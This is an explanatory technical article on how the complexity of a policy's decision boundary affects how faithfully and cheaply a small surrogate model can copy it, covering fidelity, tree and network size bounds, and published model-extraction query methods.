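# How the complexity of a policy's decision boundary affects how faithfully a small model can copy it

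## What a policy, a copy and a decision boundary are

In computer science and control engineering, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. A thermostat and a chess program both follow policies, though the chess program's is far more complicated. Many current policies are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in some environment, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its weights to favor the actions that led to more reward. The trained network may work very well, but a person can learn almost nothing about what it will do next by reading its weights.

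For this and other reasons, people train a second model, called a surrogate, to choose the same actions as the first, called the target policy. This training is called distillation. Surrogates are usually smaller than their targets. Whether a small surrogate can copy its target closely depends on how the target divides up the situations it may face, as a toy example illustrates.

### An automatic brake

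For example, a car might detect three yes/no facts, called features: whether an obstacle is near, whether its speed is high, and whether the road is wet. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are eight states. The car brakes if an obstacle is near and either the speed is high or the road is wet (or both). It therefore brakes in three of the eight states and keeps going in the other five.

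A decision tree expresses such a policy as a series of questions, with an action at each end point, or leaf. In the tree for the brake, the first question is whether an obstacle is near. If not, the first leaf is reached and the car rolls on. If so, the next question is whether the speed is high. At high speed, the car brakes. At low speed, the car brakes if the road is wet and rolls on if it is dry. Four leaves cover eight states, mostly because the first leaf covers four of them.

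Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. A decision region is a connected set of states that get the same action, and a decision boundary lies wherever two neighbours get different actions. The brake has two regions, one for each action, and the boundary separates five of the twelve neighbouring pairs. With continuous features, such as exact speed and distance, the boundary is a curve or a surface.

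Someone who cannot look inside the car can still query the policy by submitting a state and noting the action that comes back. Eight queries reveal this policy completely. A policy with twenty yes/no features would take 1,048,576 queries and one with thirty would take over a billion, so in realistic cases a surrogate learns from a sample of states and has to predict the actions for the rest.

### Fidelity, return and equivalence

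Suppose a trained surrogate ignores whether the road is wet and brakes only when an obstacle is near and the speed is high. Its tree has three leaves. It disagrees with the target in only one state (obstacle near, low speed, wet road), where the target brakes and the surrogate does not.

Fidelity is the share of states in which the two choose the same action. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write it as a probability over a stated distribution D:

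fidelity = Pr[surrogate(s) = target(s)], for a state s drawn from D.

If all eight states are equally common, the surrogate's fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%. If the disputed state makes up only 1% of the moments on real roads, the same surrogate's fidelity is 99%. Both figures are correct, so a fidelity figure has no definite meaning without the distribution of states behind it. Anyone can get a high figure by choosing states that are easy to copy.

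The 99% may also be falsely reassuring, since the one state where the surrogate and the target disagree could be the one that causes a crash. A still cruder surrogate, with only two leaves, brakes whenever an obstacle is near. It too disagrees with the target in one state, the slow approach on a dry road. With equally common states it scores the same 87.5%, but its mistake is a needless stop. Fidelity counts disagreements without accounting for how much each one matters. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to find the disagreements that would matter. It calls a state critical when the best action there is worth much more than the average action. On an empty highway a slight change of speed hardly matters, but a car has to slow down at once when the car ahead brakes hard.

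Return is the total reward a policy collects in an episode, such as one trip or one game. High fidelity and high return often go together, but a copy can have one without the other. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes two trees, each with at most 31 nodes, that copy a policy for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, with a top score of 200. One tree agreed with the policy in 86.8% of test states and earned 190.0, while the other agreed in 83.8% and earned 35.6. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), which copied policies for Atari video games, a copy for Ms. Pac-Man with 82.9% fidelity played poorly, while a tree for Road Runner with 54.7% fidelity outscored the network it came from.

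This is partly because a policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects the next state. The surrogate that fails to brake ends up closer to the obstacle than the target would ever have been, in a state it wasn't trained to handle. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs with probability ε on the states its target visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. At 99% fidelity over 100 steps, that bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. The bound improves if ε is the error rate on the states that the copy itself visits. The extra loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most loss that a single mistake can add if the target takes over afterwards.

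So "the states that occur" can mean at least two distributions, the states the target visits and the states the surrogate visits, and researchers sometimes use neither. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) scored cart-pole copies on an evenly spaced grid of states, although every episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart almost still. They suspect that a good policy rarely visits many of the grid's states, which would explain why some of their copies showed no clear relation between reward and agreement on the grid.

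Exact equivalence, the strictest standard, requires two policies to choose the same action in every possible state. Their fidelity is then 100% under any distribution of states. An equivalent copy need not have the same weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that doubling the weights going into a typical network unit and halving those going out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. They also prove that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An equivalent copy also has all the original policy's flaws, so equivalence is the wrong goal for someone who only wants good performance.

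### How complex a boundary is

The braking policy has a simple boundary. For contrast, an unrealistic policy with the same three features and eight states could brake whenever an odd number of the features is "yes". Changing any single feature would then change the action, so each state would be its own region.

Tree size reflects the difference. The smallest tree for the sensible brake has four leaves, because a tree with three leaves contains only two questions and the action depends on all three features. The odd-number brake needs eight leaves, one per state. A policy is compact for trees if a tree with few leaves can represent it. For larger policies, the smallest tree is hard to find. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) restates an earlier proof that, even given a correct tree, finding one within a fixed factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. Failing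 to find a small tree is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

For neural networks, researchers often count linear regions instead. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the features. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) identified each region by which units were above their thresholds, then counted the regions a policy crossed along the path of its visited states. They mainly studied simulated walking and swimming robots, with networks of 32 to 192 units. The count was roughly proportional to the number of units, and depth had a small additional effect. Training raised the density of regions along the final policy's path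 by only about 50%.

The number of linear regions is a doubtful guide to how hard a policy is to copy, since it rises with the size of the network and a large network may hold a simple rule. The cart-pole network that Dahlin and colleagues copied had 38,531 weights. A decision tree with three tests, specified by six numbers, earned the same perfect return. Linear regions also differ from decision regions, because adjacent linear regions may lead to the same action and a decision boundary may run through a linear region.

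Sensitivity measures the boundary directly. For yes/no features, the sensitivity at a state is the number of features that would each change the action if changed alone, and the policy's sensitivity is the highest such number over all states. The sensible brake has sensitivity 2. At a slow approach on a dry road, either more speed or a wet surface would trigger braking. The odd-number brake has sensitivity 3, the maximum. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) proves that sensitivity is related to several other measures of complexity, including tree depth. For policies with yes/no features and two actions, low sensitivity guarantees a fairly shallow tree. For continuous features, the corresponding measure is the size of the smallest change to the state that changes the action.

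What these numbers mean for copying depends on the surrogate class, which is the kind of model the copy may be. The sensible brake needs four leaves as a tree, but it can also be written as a single weighted sum, with two points for a near obstacle, one for high speed and one for a wet road. The policy brakes when the total is three or more. The class matters even more for the odd-number rule. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010) note in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* that an ordinary tree for this rule must be n questions deep when there are n features, but a tree that may ask "is an odd number of these features on?" needs only one question. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports the same effect in model theft, where decision trees and forests are easier to extract with a surrogate of the same class.

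In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed a policy that advises a drone whether and how sharply to turn away from another aircraft. Dividing the seven state variables into steps gave 120 million states, and the table of scores for each action took over 2 GB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB still chose a different action from the table in more than 6% of states, while a 2.4 MB neural network represented the table well. The results are not exactly comparable, because they report the trees' errors over all states and the network's accuracy separately for each advisory (with a suitable training objective, it kept 90 to 94% of the turning advisories). Still, the size gap is large enough to suggest that the policy is hard to compress into a decision tree but not hard to compress in general.

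### Why people copy policies

The aircraft network was made for deployment on certified avionics hardware, which is old and has too little memory for the table. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and operation because it smoothed over the jumps between the table's grid points. An engineer who copies a policy to fit it on limited hardware cares about return and can accept some differences between the copy's actions and the original's.

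A related aim of copying is verification. A person or a program can check a small tree leaf by leaf, but can't check a large network this way. A proof about the copy applies to the target only if the two are equivalent, so people usually deploy the copy itself. Copies that are networks need their own proofs, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) addresses that problem for aircraft.

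A copy needs higher fidelity when it is used to explain its target. Bastani and colleagues cut their cart-pole copy down to a seven-node tree that pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. This rule treats left and right differently, which led them to a real quirk of the target, which had seen few states in which the cart moved right. But the tree earned only 152.3 of the 200 points, so the rule leaves out part of what the target does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree copy as the first step towards explanations in ordinary language. Where such a tree and its target disagree, the explanation describes the tree. VIPER, a tree-copying method from 2018, gives extra weight to the states where a wrong action reduces the reward most.

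Other people copy a model without permission, which is called model extraction or model stealing. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want to save the cost of training, from attackers, who want a private copy to practise attacks on. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, accordingly set separate conditions for matching a policy's reward and matching its actions.

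Finally, a copy can predict what an opponent will do. The best data for this comes from chess, where the target policy is a human whom nobody can query at will. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks trained on recorded online games, one for each band of player skill. The test excluded the first ten moves (five by each side), to avoid memorised openings, and moves made in time trouble, so its distribution of states is explicit. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than far stronger chess engines did. *Maia-2* (2024) explains that an engine matches a human only when the move it rates highest happens to be the one the human chose.

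For all these purposes, it helps to know in advance which policies are easy to copy. A plausible claim is that policies with few, discrete features and compact decision regions are easy to copy, while those with rich state spaces, such as camera images or free text, are hard. If that is right, small, accurate explanations are available mainly for simple tasks, and the difficulty of copying a complex policy gives its owner some protection against theft.

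The number of inputs a policy receives doesn't determine how complex its decision boundary is. If a policy says yes whenever an odd number of its 20 yes/no features are yes, an exact copy needs a decision tree with 1,048,576 leaves. If a policy receives a million-pixel image but reacts only to whether one pixel is bright, the tree needs two leaves. A tree over n yes/no features never needs more than 2ⁿ leaves. How many it needs within that limit depends on the shape of the policy's decision regions and, if an approximate copy is enough, on which states actually come up.

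## Theory: how large a faithful copy must be

A policy that depends on only two of its k yes/no features never needs more than four leaves, far below the ceiling of 2ᵏ when k is large. Most possible policies need a tree much nearer that ceiling. With 20 features and two actions, there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies, because each of the 1,048,576 states can get either action. There are far fewer small trees. Multiplying the possible shapes, tests and actions gives at most (8k)^L trees with L leaves, or 160^L for 20 features, which is less than the number of policies until L reaches about 143,000. A policy drawn at random would therefore almost certainly need more than 140,000 leaves. But nobody designs a policy by drawing actions at random, and the count doesn't show that any particular policy is complex.

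### Parity

The standard example of a policy that is complex for trees is the odd-number rule, known as parity. If a leaf's path doesn't test some feature, the states that reach the leaf come in pairs that differ only in that feature. Parity assigns different actions to the two states in each pair, but the leaf assigns them the same action, so it is right exactly half the time if all states are equally common. An exact tree must therefore test all k features on the path to every leaf, which takes 2ᵏ leaves.

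Accepting a few errors hardly reduces the number of leaves needed. With 20 features, a tree with a single leaf has a fidelity of 50%, and one with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity below 50.05%. A fidelity of 99% takes more than a million leaves.

*Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) gives a more general argument based on sensitivity, which is the number of features at a state that would each change the action if changed alone. An exact tree must test all of these features on the path that the state follows, so the state's sensitivity is at most the number of tests on that path. Averaged over all states, sensitivity is therefore at most the average path length, which is at most log₂ of the number of leaves. So a policy with average sensitivity a needs at least 2ᵃ leaves. For parity, a equals k and the bound is exact. For the sensible brake, each of the five boundary pairs counts once from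 each side, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25 and the bound is about 2.4, which means at least three leaves, although the brake needs four.

The bound can also be much too low. Suppose a policy reads 101 sensors and acts if at least 51 are on. Its average sensitivity is about 8, so the bound guarantees only about 260 leaves. But no path in an exact tree can end before it has found 51 sensors with the same reading, so every leaf is at least 51 tests deep and the tree has more than two quadrillion leaves. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues prove a related result in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*. If a policy chooses its two actions equally often and no single feature changes the action in more than 5% of states, any exact tree is at least 20 tests deep.

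### The same policies in other surrogate classes

The 101-sensor policy needs an enormous tree, but a weighted sum with one point per sensor and a threshold of 51 represents it exactly. Parity, too, is hard to copy only for some surrogate classes. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "act if an odd number of the features in group G are on", and we know the target is one of these rules. If there are k features, we can query the target on k states, each with a single feature on. The target acts exactly when that feature is in G, so the k queries identify G and give an exact copy. For 20 features that is 20 queries, far fewer than a general tree requires, mainly because we already know the rule is a parity.

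A neural network can represent parity compactly without such knowledge. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) begins with the two-feature case, known as XOR. A single weighted sum fails because no straight line separates the two states that get one action from the two that get the other, but a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) succeeds. For k features, one hidden layer of k ReLU units is enough. Each unit receives the number of features that are on, and the units' combined output is a zigzag that equals 1 when that number is odd and 0 when it is even. With 20 features, this takes about 440 weights. This result does not establish whether training would find those weights.

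### The staircase

With continuous features, a standard decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so all its cuts run parallel to the axes. This makes slanted boundaries hard to copy. Suppose a car brakes whenever its stopping distance exceeds the distance to the obstacle, with both distances scaled from 0 to 1. The boundary is then the diagonal of a unit square.

A tree can approximate the diagonal by dividing the square into n columns of equal width and cutting each column horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. In each column the tree and the policy disagree on two small triangles whose short sides are 1/(2n). Each triangle has area 1/(8n²). With two triangles per column and n columns, the total disagreement is

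n × 2 × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n).

If states are spread evenly over the square, 1% disagreement takes 25 columns, or 50 leaves, and 0.1% takes 250 columns. No other arrangement of axis-parallel cuts does better with the same number of leaves. Every leaf is a rectangle, and a leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal with width w misclassifies an area of at least w²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error of a tree with L leaves is at least 1/(2L), which is 1% for 50 leaves.

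One slanted cut copies the policy exactly, with two leaves. So does one ordinary cut, if the tree receives the difference between the two distances as an extra feature. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg built trees with slanted cuts, which were often much smaller than trees with ordinary cuts. On a task of telling faint stars from galaxies, their trees averaged 13 leaves and 95.0% accuracy, against 78 leaves and 93.3% for C4.5, a standard axis-parallel method. On a set of iris measurements, slanted cuts barely reduced the number of leaves. *Proper decision trees* (2025) also considers cuts along curved surfaces, which let a single test capture a circular boundary.

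Counting leaves somewhat understates the size of slanted trees because, as Murthy and colleagues note, each slanted test holds more information. With d features, it contains d + 1 numbers. Slanted tests are also harder to find. Murthy and colleagues generated 2,000 examples with ten features, labelled by whether the first five added up to less than the last five. Two leaves are enough for this rule, but the basic version of their search produced 67 leaves and 89.8% accuracy. With 20 random restarts and up to 20 random jumps, it reached 13.9 leaves and 97.2% accuracy. Another method, which trains a linear rule at each node, needed 2.2 leaves on average.

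The staircase needs far more columns as the number of relevant features grows. With d relevant features, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. A tree has to divide d − 1 of the features into n steps each, which makes n^(d−1) columns, and then cut each column once along the last feature. For a flat boundary that slants across all the features, the disagreement still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. At 25 steps per feature, three features take 625 columns and ten take about 3.8 trillion. If the boundary involves only two of the ten features, 25 columns are enough.

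Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, prove a similar law for networks. To approximate any rule whose boundary has smoothness β (roughly the number of times one can differentiate the boundary) with error ε, a network needs on the order of ε^(−2(d−1)/β) non-zero weights. Here ε is a root-mean-square error, so the share of states on which the network and the rule disagree is proportional to ε². With ten features (d = 10), halving that share multiplies the required number of weights by 2⁹ = 512 when β = 1, but only by 2³ = 8 when β = 3.

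This requirement holds for the hardest rules in the class, but a flat boundary needs very few weights in any number of dimensions. Petersen and Voigtlaender also show that if the policy first reduces its d inputs smoothly to k quantities and then decides on those, the exponent contains k − 1 instead of d − 1. For example, if a driving policy receives a million pixels but reacts only to the distance and speed of the car ahead, the law for two features applies, apart from constant factors that may be large.

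### One feature and two million regions

A policy can be complex even if the state is a single number. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a decision problem in which the dynamics (the rules that determine the next state) are very simple but the best policy is extremely fragmented.

The state s is a number from 0 up to 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole part, so 0.65 becomes 1.3 and then 0.3. Action 1 doubles s, adds 2^(−H), and then drops the whole part. For each action, the graph of the next state against s has at most three straight pieces. The reward is 1 if s is at least one half and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for choosing action 1.

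H is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter when choosing an action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, and H = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, H is 20.

In binary, doubling s and dropping the whole part deletes its first digit and moves the others one place left. The reward depends on the first digit, which is 1 exactly when s is at least one half. Adding 2^(−H) changes the digit in place H, which will reach the front some steps later. The best policy therefore depends on digit H + 1, which is about to move into place H. It takes action 1 if that digit is 0, turning it into a 1 that will earn a reward later, and action 0 if the digit is already 1, leaving it unchanged.

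If γ = 0.75, then H = 4, and the fifth binary digit of the state determines the better action. The state 0.65 is 0.10100… in binary, so its fifth digit is 0. Action 1 leads to 0.3625, and choosing action 0 from then on leads to 0.725, 0.45 and 0.9. Choosing action 0 from the start leads to 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The rewards differ only at the last state, where the reward is 1 for 0.9 and 0 for 0.4. Discounted to the time of the choice, the extra reward is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This is more than the fee of about 0.21, so action 1 is better.

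The digit in place H + 1 alternates between 0 and 1 across 2^(H+1) equal intervals, so the best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. That is 32 pieces for H = 4 and 2,097,152 for H = 20. An exact tree with threshold tests on s needs a leaf for every piece. For H = 20, a tree with 1,000 leaves agrees with the policy in at most 50.03% of evenly spread states, about as bad as its result on parity. But two leaves are enough if the tree receives digit H + 1 as a feature. Two are also enough if it receives each of the first 21 digits as a separate feature, so in this case having more features allows a smaller tree.

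Dong and colleagues also prove that small networks lose reward on this problem. To earn at least 92% of the best possible return, a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network can't produce that many if its depth is fixed and its width grows only polynomially with H. A policy with few pieces takes the same action across long stretches of states where the right action keeps alternating, so it is wrong about half the time. It also can't steer towards easier states, because the states it visits remain almost evenly spread. The proof assumes that H is above 500, which means a discount factor above 0.998.

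However, the possible loss is limited. A one-leaf copy that always chooses action 0 earns one half per step on average. The best policy earns the same for its first H steps and almost 1 per step after that, but those later steps carry only about 37% of the total discounted weight. For large H, the one-leaf copy gets about 73% of the best return with a fidelity of 50%.

The fixed number of layers is essential. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, studied the same alternating pattern using 2ᵏ evenly spaced points on a line, labeled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. For k = 41, which corresponds to H = 40, a two-layer network with up to 262,144 units per layer mislabels at least a sixth of the points, while an 82-layer network with two units per layer labels them all correctly. Every two layers of the deeper network fold the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself so that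 its two halves coincide, and each further fold doubles the number of alternations. Adding layers therefore multiplies the number of pieces, which grows only additively with extra units in a layer. The folded pattern, shifted by half an interval, is exactly the policy of Dong and colleagues.

A surrogate that plans ahead can be small too. Dong and colleagues show that if it knows the dynamics and searches k steps ahead, it needs a stored function with only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, half as many for each extra step. But a simple search has to try 2ᵏ action sequences, so the surrogate uses more computing time to save storage. They also tried a deep network that imitates this planning layer by layer, and found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

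### Policies that no small model can represent

Extra depth lets the surrogate copy the policy in these examples, but not in general. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues describe decision problems that have short descriptions but whose good policies can't be computed by any small circuit, whatever its depth. The policy acts as an all-powerful prover that must convince a simple checker that a statement is true. If small circuits could do this well, they could also solve every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. The result applies even to policies that earn only a small fraction of the best return. Changing the surrogate class doesn't help, because circuits can simulate practically any standard model. Extra features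 would help only if they already contained the results of the hard computation.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a more concrete case. The state contains a logical formula, and the policy can give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or try to build a solution for a reward of 1 if it succeeds. The best first action depends on whether the formula has a solution, and deciding that is NP-complete. Under a standard assumption, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent the best policy, although such a network can represent the dynamics.

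Copying the actions may still be much easier than copying the target's estimates of future reward. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem in which every action flips two yes/no features and the only reward comes when all are off. That state is reachable only from states with an even number of features on, so an exact estimate of future reward must account for parity. A good policy can ignore parity and switch off the first two features that are on. Feng and Zhong prove the same kind of gap for a broad family of problems. They also fitted networks of several sizes to data from trained agents in four simulated robot tasks. In every case, the error was largest for the estimates of future reward, smaller for the policy and smallest for the environment's dynamics.

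### Worst cases and trained policies

Most of these theorems concern the best possible policy for a problem, but the target is usually a trained network, whose size limits how complex its policy can be. If the network is too small to represent the best policy, training will produce a simpler one, and a surrogate only has to match that. With one continuous feature and two actions, a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units has at most 65 linear pieces. The preferred action can change at most once within each piece, so a tree with 66 leaves can copy the network exactly. With more features the limit is much looser, and the number of regions in a trained network has to be measured.

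Dong and colleagues looked for complex policies outside their own construction. They generated 1,000 random problems with one continuous feature, piecewise linear dynamics with at most four pieces, and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated dynamics that fluctuated more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of problems. Complex policies therefore occur beyond one contrived example, though the second figure is partly due to a procedure designed to produce them. In all the more realistic simulated tasks they tested, including a humanoid robot and a hand that turns a cube, a sufficiently large network matched the best known performance.

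How hard parity is to copy also depends on how often each state occurs. Suppose each of 20 features is on 1% of the time, independently of the others. A tree can test the features one by one and act as soon as it finds one that is on. This tree has 21 leaves and is wrong only when a positive even number of features are on, so its fidelity is 98.4%. If all states were equally common, the same tree would do hardly better than chance.

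A small model may perform well without being a faithful copy. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the small tree with the highest return instead of training it to imitate a better policy. Trees with seven tests came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 small problems. Trees trained by VIPER to imitate the best policy under the same size limit did significantly worse, because they used some of their leaves on states they never reached when run. Exact tree copies of the best policies were orders of magnitude larger.

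## Theory: how many queries a faithful copy needs

Even if a small, faithful copy of a policy exists, an outsider has to find it by querying the policy. The number of queries needed depends mostly on how many different policies the target might be.

### A counting bound

Suppose the target is a decision tree with s leaves, d yes/no features and A possible actions. The copier knows s, d and A but nothing else about the tree. They draw m states at random, query the target on each, and look for a tree with s leaves that gives the same action as the target on all m states. At least one such tree exists, because the target is one.

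The danger is that the copier finds a different tree, which fits the m states by luck and is wrong elsewhere. Counting shapes, tests and actions as before gives at most (4dA)ˢ trees. Call a tree bad if its fidelity is below 1 − ε. A bad tree matches the target on all m random states with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any bad tree does so is therefore less than (4dA)ˢ × e^(−εm). To push this down to δ, it is enough to make

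m = [s ln(4dA) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

queries. The copy then has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces this kind of guarantee to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

With four actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Leaves | Features | Possible states | Random queries |
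|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | about 1 million | about 980 |
| 8 | 200 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 1,350 |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 1 million | about 115,000 |

Going from 20 features to 200 adds only about 370 queries, because d is inside the logarithm. The number of leaves is outside it, so 125 times as many leaves take about 117 times as many queries. Having many features therefore adds little difficulty if the policy divides up the states simply. For the eight-leaf tree with 20 features, 99% fidelity takes about 4,900 queries and 99.9% takes about 49,000. Raising confidence by lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds only about 220 queries.

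The formula gives a sufficient number of queries, which may be far more than necessary. For the toy brake, with four leaves, three features and two actions, it gives 314 queries, although there are only eight states to query.

The guarantee also requires the queries to come from the same distribution as the states on which we measure fidelity. If a copier queries a driving policy only in motorway states, the guarantee doesn't cover how closely the copy matches the policy in a town.

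The other condition is that the target is a tree with s leaves. If it isn't, every tree of that size makes some mistakes, and the copier has to estimate which one makes the fewest. The standard argument then gives a bound with ε² in the denominator instead of ε. Measuring the fidelity of every eight-leaf tree to within five percentage points takes about 10,000 queries, and the best of these trees may still be a poor copy. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) similarly finds that distillation needs very few samples whenever a perfect copy is possible, but may need many otherwise.

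### Policies without a compact form

Now suppose each of the 1,048,576 states is independently assigned one of the four actions at random. Each query then reveals the action in only one state, and the copier's guesses for the states it hasn't seen are right a quarter of the time. After 980 queries the copy's fidelity is about 25.07%, against a guaranteed 95% for the eight-leaf tree. Reaching 95% takes queries on about 979,000 different states, or about 2.8 million queries if the states are drawn at random, because some states are drawn more than once.

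Between these extremes, the guarantee weakens as the number of leaves grows. With 20 features, the counting bound exceeds the number of states at about 9,000 leaves, so querying every state would take fewer queries than the bound.

A compact policy can be copied in nearly all states with few queries, but copying it in every state can take far more. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens for only one combination. A tree that checks the switches one at a time needs just 21 leaves. But each failed query rules out only one combination, so finding the right one may take over a million queries. A copy that never opens has a fidelity of 99.9999%, but it is useless to anyone who wants to open the lock.

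### Choosing the queries

A copier who can choose which states to query often needs far fewer queries. Suppose a car brakes above some unknown speed between 0 and 100 km/h. The copier first asks about 50 km/h, which rules out half of the range. Ten queries that each halve the remaining range locate the threshold to within 0.1 km/h. With random speeds, the copier needs about 3,000 queries to be 95% sure of the same precision. The number of queries grows in proportion to log(1/ε) with halving and to 1/ε with random sampling.

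The same trick finds the relevant features. If two states get different actions and differ in 200 yes/no features, the copier can query a third state that takes half of those features from one state and half from the other. The third state's action must differ from that of at least one of the original states, so the copier keeps the third state and that original one, which differ in only 100 features. After eight such queries, the remaining pair differs in one feature, and changing it changes the action. This only works once the copier has found two states with different actions, which is the hard part with the lock.

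In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used halving to recover whole trees branch by branch. Commercial prediction services returned a confidence score with each answer, and most leaves had a unique combination of answer and score, so the combination identified the leaf. The attack starts in a random state and varies one feature at a time. For a numerical feature, it searches by halving for the values at which the leaf changes. For a categorical feature, such as color, it tries every value. This reveals all the conditions that define the leaf and produces states in neighbouring leaves. The attack repeats the process from those states until it finds no new leaves.

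On a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves and 11 features, this took 1,722 queries and recovered the tree exactly. A second version took 1,150, because the service also accepted states with missing features, and its replies to those revealed which feature the tree would test next. A tax tree with 318 leaves and 31 features took 101,057 queries, or 29,609 with missing features. Without missing features, the method used about six queries per leaf and feature on the credit tree and about ten on the tax tree. It tests every feature at every leaf, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features rather than only with its logarithm.

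This attack depends on the scores to distinguish a tree's leaves. A tree for a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 different combinations of answer and score, so the slower version of the attack couldn't distinguish many of them. Its copy agreed with the target in only 86.4% of evenly spread states.

### Answers that contain more than an action

Confidence scores help even more when the target is a weighted sum of its features. Each score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, so d + 1 queries determine all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models exactly. With only the predicted classes, their best general method needed 827 on average to reach 99% agreement. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights, 1,112 queries with scores gave 98.2% agreement on test data, and 11,125 queries gave 99.96%.

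Some services also return a counterfactual, which is the nearest state that would have received a different action. A bank might do this to tell a rejected applicant what would have to change. For the lock with 20 switches, a single counterfactual reveals the combination.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives an algorithm that uses such answers to copy trees and forests (groups of trees that decide together) exactly. The algorithm starts with a box that contains all states and queries its center. If the service finds a state in the box with a different action, the algorithm splits the box at the threshold that separates that state from the center and repeats the process on each part. Otherwise, the whole box gets the center's action and is finished. When every box is finished, the copy is guaranteed to be equivalent to the target.

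The worst case is a policy that divides the states like a chessboard. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, the algorithm may need 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_d + 1) − 1 queries. With 20 thresholds in total, that is 241 queries if they are split evenly between two features, but 118,097 if ten features have two each. The paper also constructs trees with a single long branch on which the algorithm does equally badly. Such a tree with 20 thresholds has only 21 leaves, and someone who already knew the tree could confirm it with 41 queries. The algorithm wastes queries finding the same thresholds again in one box after another. The paper proves that no method that cuts up boxes in this way has a better worst-case ratio.

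The measured counts are much lower. The experiments included forests trained on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending. Copying a forest of five trees with 487 nodes took 74 queries on average, and copying a forest of 50 trees with 9,151 nodes took 148. The larger forest had 19 times as many nodes but needed only twice as many queries, because most of its nodes were redundant and a much smaller tree could represent the same decisions. The number of queries tracked the complexity of the boundary more closely than the size of the forest. However, the boundary's complexity was limited because the data had only five features, none of them continuous.

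A complex boundary gives little protection if an attacker can observe which way the target tree branches at each internal question, because the attacker can then rebuild the tree question by question. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) observed these branches in trees running inside supposedly secure hardware.

### Measured error curves

Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, measured how quickly a copy's errors disappear as the number of queries grows. The targets were yes/no classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and the copies were of the same type. One target predicted the incomes of people in California from 68 features. This table gives the share of test cases in which copy and target disagreed:

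| Queries | Random cases, class only | Chosen cases, class only | Random cases, class and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
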